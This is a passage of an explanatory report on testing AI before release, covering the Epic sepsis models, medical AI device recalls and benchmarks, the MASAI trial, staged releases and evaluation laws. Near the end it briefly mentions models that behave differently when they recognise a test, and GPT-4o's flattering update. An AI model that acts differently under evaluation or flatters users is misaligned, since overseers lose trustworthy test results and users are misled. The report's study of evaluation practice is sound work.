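- With only the predictions made before any sign that doctors were treating or testing for sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

In 85% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Some of the drop may be because an early prediction has less information to draw on. Ordering a blood test or fluids also doesn't prove that a doctor has recognised sepsis. But the model was supposed to warn doctors about patients whose sepsis they had not yet recognised, and this evidence suggests it couldn't identify them.

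#### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

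The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC does not depend on any one threshold. The hospital's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The lack of local tuning is a fairer objection, since a model adjusted to the hospital's patients might have done better, but many hospitals were using the model as supplied.

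Whether the potential benefit to the 183 patients justifies using the model depends on the burden of its alerts. The model flagged 38 stays for each of these patients. Responding to the alerts takes time that staff could spend on other patients, and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The Michigan study did not measure the model's effect on deaths, which is the outcome that matters most. A model with a poor AUC could still save lives if its alerts made staff more watchful. But the model may not have caused the reduction, because hospitals often improve sepsis treatment in other ways when they introduce an alert.

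#### Results at other hospitals

Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.65 across three studies of the original model, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. How common a disease is does not by itself change the AUC, so the likely reason is that very ill patients resemble one another, whether or not they have sepsis.

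The other two studies were both from Michigan and covered overlapping periods, so the average counts some hospital stays twice and is based on less variety than it seems. Still, every result was below Epic's range.

Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, came closer to the company's reported performance. Patel and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.79, compared with an average of 0.80 in Epic's own figures.

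#### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on this version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The new model combines many decision trees, uses an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and can be trained on a hospital's own patients.

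The first external validation of Epic's updated sepsis model at several health systems came out in February 2026, more than three years after the model's release. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. On the same patients, the old version had a lower AUC at all four systems, ranging from 0.65 to 0.84.

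Some of the improvement over the 2021 result comes from a change in which patients were counted. The 2021 study covered hospital stays, whereas the new one included everyone who visited the emergency department, many of whom were not very ill. The typical visit lasted about five hours at two of the four systems, which also had the highest AUCs. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis, and every such pair raises the AUC.

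In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing its scores to clinicians, so that they could measure its accuracy before deciding whether to use it. The AUC was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The overall AUC also depended on how sepsis was defined, and was 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions.

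The revised model relies much less on doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues repeated the test from Kamran's study and found that, under the Sepsis-3 definition, removing predictions made after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the AUC. Doctors also often order a lactate blood test when they suspect sepsis. Removing predictions made after the first lactate test lowered the AUC to 0.75, which is still far better than the original model's result.

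Most alerts are still false. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of cases, and between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model. Reaching that sensitivity required a threshold of 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

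Disease frequency does not explain all of the differences. Only 1.8% of the encounters analysed at MetroHealth in Cleveland involved sepsis, compared with 4.1% at Michigan. Alerts were still right more often at MetroHealth (20% compared with 13%) because specificity was higher (96% compared with 83%).

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model detected about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Doctors may recognise patients who are this ill on arrival without a model, but a hospital should not expect the model to find them.

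All four health systems had first trained the model on their own patients' data, so the results do not apply to a hospital that skips this step. Neither study tested whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes.

Epic responded to the critical review by Patel and colleagues in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, saying that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that outsiders had now validated the current one. Both points are correct. But Epic's figures from August 2025 show that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model four years after the Michigan study. The revised model was running in 731 hospitals before anyone had published a validation covering several health systems.

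### COVID-19 imaging models

Epic tested its model on a large number of patients, but researchers who built models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans often used whatever images they could find. They published these models quickly in the first months of the pandemic. In a 2021 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 papers and preprints from January to early October 2020, of which 415 remained after an initial screening. Only 62 of those met basic standards of quality and documentation, and the reviewers judged that none of the 62 models was fit for potential clinical use.

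Studies commonly took their COVID-19 images from adults and their images without COVID-19 from a public collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model can score highly on such data by recognising children, without learning anything about COVID-19. People also built new public datasets by combining older ones under new names, so a team that downloaded two of these could have the same patient's scan in both its training set and its test set. The section on data leakage describes both problems, sampling bias and duplicates.

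An ordinary held-out test set contains the same faults as the training set, so it would not have exposed either problem. Testing the models on adults from another hospital, some with COVID-19 and some without, probably would have. The review did not track which of the published models hospitals used, so it does not show how many patients were affected. When teams use the same few collections of images, their results may agree only because of the flaws in those collections, as with the faulty baseline that several language-model papers shared.

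### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many AI tools before companies can sell them for medical use. Nearly all of them go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The route does not require a prospective study, in which researchers recruit patients and then follow what happens to them.

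Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the usual rate for 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

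The gap in recall rates does not show that validation prevents recalls, because other differences between the devices could explain much of it. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and found a similar pattern. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. However, hardware can have faults unrelated to the model, and manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products.

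Unlike Lee and colleagues, Ren and colleagues accounted for this and many other factors. They estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study (uncertainty interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and a 3.7% risk with one (1.2% to 12.7%). The intervals overlap almost completely, so the link between missing validation and recalls is plausible but weak.

Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy. A company that monitors its product closely may recall it more often than one that doesn't, and an inaccurate tool may stay on sale for years if nobody checks it. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' numbers, but it did not identify a specific error.

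In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death or serious illness. They found the trials mostly through links in FDA documents, so they probably missed some. Even if the true numbers are several times higher, they are still a small share of the total.

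Not every device needs such a trial. For a tool that measures tumour size on scans, comparing its measurements with those of experts is an adequate test. The case for a trial is stronger when a tool changes which patients get treatment, because its benefit then depends on how doctors use its output.

### Language models and medical questions

Leading large language models do very well on medical question sets, which are among the most popular benchmarks for such models. *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, a stress test published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, examined how meaningful these scores are. In the preprint, Gu (2025) reports that leading models could often guess the right answer after the researchers removed key inputs, such as the image a question asked about. Slight changes to a prompt could also confuse the models,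 and some of their written reasoning was convincing but wrong.

If a model can answer a question about an X-ray without seeing the image, a correct answer is not evidence that it can read X-rays. It may have used clues in the wording or memorized the question from its training data. The score then overstates the model's medical skill, even if the model also reads X-rays well. This is partly a problem with the benchmarks. Clinicians who reviewed them for the study found that they varied widely in what they measured.

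The paper's error rates should not be applied to current models. The preprint dates from September 2025, nine months before publication, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Queen and Zou found that, among other claims about language models, reported failures of ability go out of date fastest. The criticism of the benchmarks lasts longer, because a question that can be answered without its image is a bad test of any model's ability to read images.

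A test of a newer product gives more direct evidence about use by patients. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026, and it soon reached millions of users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a later study that used 60 cases written by clinicians, each with 16 variations in circumstances, for a total of 960 responses. In 52% of the responses to emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The cases included diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment.

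The 960 responses provide less information than 960 separate cases would, since 16 versions of one case are likely to produce similar mistakes. Written cases also differ from real conversations, in which a worried user may add details or ask again. The study does not show how many users came to harm, or whether they would have made better decisions without the chatbot. But 52% is a high rate for a failure that can be fatal, and outsiders measured it only after the launch.

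### A screening tool tested in a randomised trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden is an example of stronger evidence. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

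The researchers assigned each woman to a group at random, so the groups should have been alike in every other respect. They compared the whole procedure, including how radiologists responded to the program, and not just the program's accuracy on stored images. In 2023, they published a planned safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, which found that the AI procedure detected at least as many cancers with 44% fewer readings.

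That was encouraging but not conclusive, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and finding those is not a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that the screening missed. The results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
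| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result just met that standard. This made the procedure attractive, because it also saved radiologists a great deal of time.

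The trial took place in one country, with one program and experienced radiologists, so a screening service elsewhere would still need to check its own results. It also hasn't shown whether fewer women die. A trial of this kind takes years, and the software may have changed by the time it ends. The developers of a sepsis model could reasonably object that they can't wait that long for every update. A silent run like the one at Mass General Brigham, which took less than six months, would have exposed the original sepsis model's low accuracy before any nurse received an alert.

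## Tests between a finding and its release

A silent run is one of several tests a team can do before releasing a product that relies on a promising result. Teams usually start with tests that affect nobody and end with tests on real users, because a fault does the least damage if they find it before anyone depends on the system.

Suppose a company gets a million customer messages a day and uses a program to send each one to a department. The company wants to retrain the program with the new method from the invented example. So far, the only evidence for the method is an eight-item lead on a benchmark.

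### Seven tests in order

The company could start by having a second team replicate the finding, which can expose a lucky seed, a weak baseline or data leakage. By the earlier calculation, the team would need about seven runs per method. But replication does not test whether the finding holds for the company's customers, whose messages may be quite unlike the benchmark.

The next test uses the company's own data. Staff take a few thousand recent messages, all newer than the training data, and record the right department for each. They then measure the model's accuracy on the mix of messages the company actually gets. *The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, recommends also trying a very simple model, to check whether the complicated one is worth its cost. A fault that affects only a few customers can still go undetected in a random sample.

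Stress tests check for such faults by scoring chosen groups and conditions separately. Breck and colleagues describe an update that improves accuracy by 1% worldwide but halves it in one country. They suggest requiring each group's error rate to stay below a fixed limit, such as 5%, and to hardly change from the previous release.

Small groups make these pass marks hard to apply. Suppose the program's true error rate is 3% in each of 20 groups, and the company tests 100 messages from each. Each group has an 18% chance of producing five or more errors and failing the 5% limit, so a program that is good enough for every group would still fail in at least one of them 98% of the time. With 1,000 messages per group, that would happen only about 1% of the time. Stress tests also miss any group or condition that nobody thought to include.

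In a silent run, the new program receives live messages alongside the old one, but the company acts only on the old program's answers. This can reveal that the live system prepares its inputs differently from the training system. For example, the training data may count a customer's past complaints from a complete archive, while the live system uses a faster database that lacks the latest ones. Breck and colleagues found that such mismatches had caused problems for many Google teams, but few tested for them. The test is simple in principle, since it only has to check that both systems compute identical values for the same message.

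A silent run cannot show how people react to the new program's answers, because nobody sees them. This matters little for sorting messages but a lot for a chatbot, where what a user writes next depends on the chatbot's previous answer.

In a staged release, or canary, the new program handles perhaps 1% of messages at first and more as it proves reliable. A company should write down a stopping rule beforehand, such as returning to the old program if staff have to redirect more than 4% of messages on any day. OpenAI had no such rule when its test results and testers disagreed about the GPT-4o update. A company also has to be able to restore the old program quickly, and Breck and colleagues advise practising this when there is no emergency. Staged releases were common at Google, mostly where existing tools made them easy. One team without such tools found its only attempt so painful that it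 vowed never to try again.

A stopping rule can show that a program is bad enough to withdraw, but not that it is better than the old one. If complaints drop in the week of the release, the reason may be a public holiday. A randomised comparison assigns customers by chance to the old or new program over the same period, so a holiday affects both groups. It measures the overall effect of the change, including how staff and customers respond to it.

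Detecting changes in rare outcomes requires very large groups, though. If one customer in 10,000 leaves because of a misdirected message, a test needs about 235,000 customers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Even MASAI, with more than 105,000 women, could not establish whether AI reduced interval cancers.

After release, the company monitors the program, because customers and products change. This is easiest when the right answer soon becomes clear, as when staff redirect a message. Otherwise the company can pay people to label a sample of live messages. Monitoring detects harm only after it has happened, and misses any harm that nobody records. Several of the Google teams did no monitoring of their own because they expected a larger service to detect any problem. Breck and colleagues point out that a small system's errors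 can be hidden by normal variation in a large one.

### What a perfect score can rule out

Suppose the program sorts 300 test messages without a mistake. If its true failure rate is $p$, and the messages are independent and representative of real use, the chance of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

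$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 300 tests without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. A product used a million times a day could therefore pass all 300 tests and still fail 10,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to establish that. To rule out more than one failure a day, the company would need three million tests without a failure. A single failure in the 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

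Both conditions often fail. If the company made its 300 messages by rewording 30 originals, it has closer to 30 tests, and the limit rises to about 10%.

Failures also tend to cluster in particular groups. Suppose the program always misreads one dialect, which accounts for 0.5% of messages. A random sample of 300 messages has a 22% chance of containing none in that dialect, while a stress test with 20 such messages would expose the fault. The rule also gives no limit on how often people who are trying to make a system misbehave will succeed, because they do not choose their inputs at random.

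### When a small release is a good test

If the company releases the program for 1% of messages, it can test the program on 10,000 real messages a day. A fault that affects one message in 1,000 would appear about ten times on the first day. Staff would forward those messages to the right department after a short delay, and the company could restore the old program. For a product like this, a small release is probably a better test than another month in the laboratory, because the messages are real and the company soon learns which answers were wrong.

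If a product is used a million times a day, a fault that affects one use in a million would occur about once every 100 days in a 1% release and about once a day in a full release. The fault hardly matters if it misdirects a message, but it matters a great deal if it causes the system to tell a patient with a heart attack to wait until morning, because restoring the old software does not undo the harm to that patient.

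A small release can also pass every check yet reveal little about harms that are delayed, unreported or mistaken for success. In breast screening, a missed cancer may take a year or more to be discovered, and by then the program may have read many thousands of mammograms. A developer may never learn of a false accusation that a student cannot disprove. With GPT-4o, users liked the flattering version, so the harm looked like a good result.

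### The cost of testing and the case for speed

Testing also has victims, if it delays something that works. Suppose a test takes $T$ months and always gives the right answer. The system works with probability $q$, and then brings a benefit $b$ for each month of use. If it does not work, it does harm $h$ each month until somebody notices after $D$ months and withdraws it. Leaving aside the price of the test, releasing the system immediately is better on average if

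$$q\,b\,T > (1-q)\,h\,D.$$

Suppose a test takes six months, and an idea that works does as much good each month as one that fails does harm. In the earlier example, an idea with one win in a flexible analysis had a 16% chance of working, so releasing it immediately is better than testing it first only if somebody would notice a failure within about five weeks. After an independent confirmation, the chance was 75%, and the limit rises to 18 months. Early replication can therefore justify less testing later. Real tests are less valuable than this calculation assumes because their results are sometimes wrong. They are more valuable if a failure would cause serious harm, which can easily outweigh the benefit.

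Both sides can cite the sepsis models. Hospitals that waited for a broad validation of the revised model might have kept the weaker original for years. But hospitals had used the original for years before outsiders published its accuracy, so a company that expects to notice faults quickly needs some reason to believe that it will.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, which have a direct interest in lighter rules. Still, it accepts that rules can be too strict or too lax, and it supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Those are sensible criteria for deciding how much to test. A program that drafts letters for a doctor to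 check needs less testing than one that orders treatment itself.

Smaller organisations need tests they can afford. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, reports that experts at one of its meetings favoured "minimum viable evaluations", a basic standard of data collection for governments and charities that cannot pay for the most advanced methods. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advises evaluators to decide first which results would change the next step, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. A test is not worth paying for if the company would release its product whatever the result.

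### Checklists and standards

Breck and colleagues turned their recommendations into an early checklist of 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for doing a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for a system that repeats the test automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team with 7, 6 and 5 points in three groups and half a point for monitoring therefore scores 0.5, which they interpret as a warning of possible serious gaps. They call any score above 5 exceptional.

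A survey of teams at Google found no test that more than 80% of them used. One team discovered a thousand lines of untested code that prepared all its model's inputs. Another ran a worldwide service but could not detect bad predictions confined to one country. A speech team was confident that its system could not be biased, because it handled only "vectors of numbers", until the interviewers asked whether it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

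The score measures how many of the tests a team does, not how well its system performs on them. Breck and colleagues compared the scores with their impressions of Google's systems, but they give no evidence that teams with higher scores have fewer failures. The checklist also best suits programs whose results can be checked within minutes, such as those that predict clicks on advertisements. It is less well suited to chatbots, because their answers can be wrong in many ways and users may never report the errors.

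El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that teams should treat evaluation as a continuing control instead of a final checkpoint, especially for agents that use tools. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a guide to automated tests in July, but it leaves out adversarial testing, the extra difficulties of testing agents, and the interpretation of results. A company about to release an agent would therefore still have to work out much of its testing itself.

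Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found gaps in how developers and evaluators had reported 101,843 results for 5,816 models. One of the researchers, David Manheim, also heads methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, a project to agree on standards for evaluations. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the project as a preregistered Delphi consultation. In a Delphi consultation, experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others' answers.

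In *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Manheim discusses unclear reports, developers who train models to the test, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Agreement among experts could help a lot with unclear reports, because it would give evaluators a common list of what to report, but it would help less with the other two problems. It also cannot establish that a test predicts how a system behaves after release, which requires data from systems already in use.

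### What the law requires in late 2026

Some laws require a company to show that a particular system works. Others require it to publish a framework describing how it intends to manage risks.

| Rule | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Show that a device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on sale | Now |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
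| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model and reduce the risks | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

#### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA has long been responsible for authorising medical devices, but how to handle changes to a model is a newer question. Under final guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). This suits models that need regular retraining, provided the planned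 tests are good. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

Rules for generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images, are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA asked in a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) how to test devices that use it before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October include draft guidance on generative AI and the final version of its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

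#### The EU AI Act

Of these laws, the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring systematic testing. Its *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, to test them before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The article doesn't set the thresholds, which will depend largely on technical standards that European bodies are still writing.

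Those standards are late, so the EU has postponed the duty. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, most stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before their deadline have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* adds that a company may keep selling copies of an unchanged design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be sold unchanged for years without having to meet Article 9.

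Providers of the largest general-purpose models have had separate duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires them to evaluate these models with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, and *Recital 114* (European Commission) allows the testing to be internal or independent. The rules aim to find and reduce large-scale risks, so a model can satisfy them and still be bad at the task a customer buys it for.

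#### California and New York

The two state laws apply to large developers of the most capable models. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, reports that New York's law covers those with annual revenue above $500 million and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. But neither law sets a standard of accuracy, so a company could publish an excellent framework and still sell a poor medical chatbot. The reporting duties also begin only after something has gone wrong.

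### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check much more if they work inside a company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

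These arrangements could solve a long-standing problem for outside researchers, who see only the finished model and the results its developer chose to publish. An evaluator with employee-like access may be able to find out how many variants the company tried and which tests it dropped. However, the companies agreed to the arrangements voluntarily and helped set the terms. The evaluators also focus mainly on whether advanced models are dangerous, so a hospital or school still has to test a product on its own patients or students.

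An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites a survey that found existing standards for evaluating AI systems minimal at best, though a later study found some convergence on the EU AI Act and a US government framework. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies might work. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know this work well and stand to gain if demand for it grows.

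Another proposal would make results easier to compare. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that companies hand their internal tests to third parties, who would run them on many companies' models and publish the scores but not the questions. Keeping the questions secret would also reduce contamination. Until such third parties exist, the paper suggests that companies agree on a single way to run public benchmarks and report the results jointly.

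### Policy that rests on unreplicated research

Policymakers depend on published research too. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that the amount of unreliable AI research prevents policymakers from telling which risks deserve priority and makes it easier for companies to shape regulation in their favour. They recommend preregistration, larger samples and more publication of negative results, and suggest that governments provide computing power for better experiments.

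The main parallel comes from economics. In 2010, a paper by Reinhart and Rogoff reported that countries grow more slowly once their debt passes certain levels, and governments cited it in support of spending cuts. Other researchers who tried to repeat the analysis found missing data and calculation errors, and saw no consistent pattern after correcting them. The paper influenced the debate for years before the correction, but it was not the only reason for the cuts, so nobody can say how much it changed.

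Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams do not identify an AI law that relies on a result that later failed. Their evidence on AI research is also weak, since they measure openness by counting the NeurIPS papers that mention GitHub. There is still a real risk that a law will rely on such a result, and it may be greater in AI because even a correct finding about language models can stop being true before the law takes effect.

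A law that bans or exempts a technique because of one published experiment is only as sound as that experiment. A law like the AI Act's Article 9 is less vulnerable to an unreliable finding because it requires new evidence about the system a company wants to sell.
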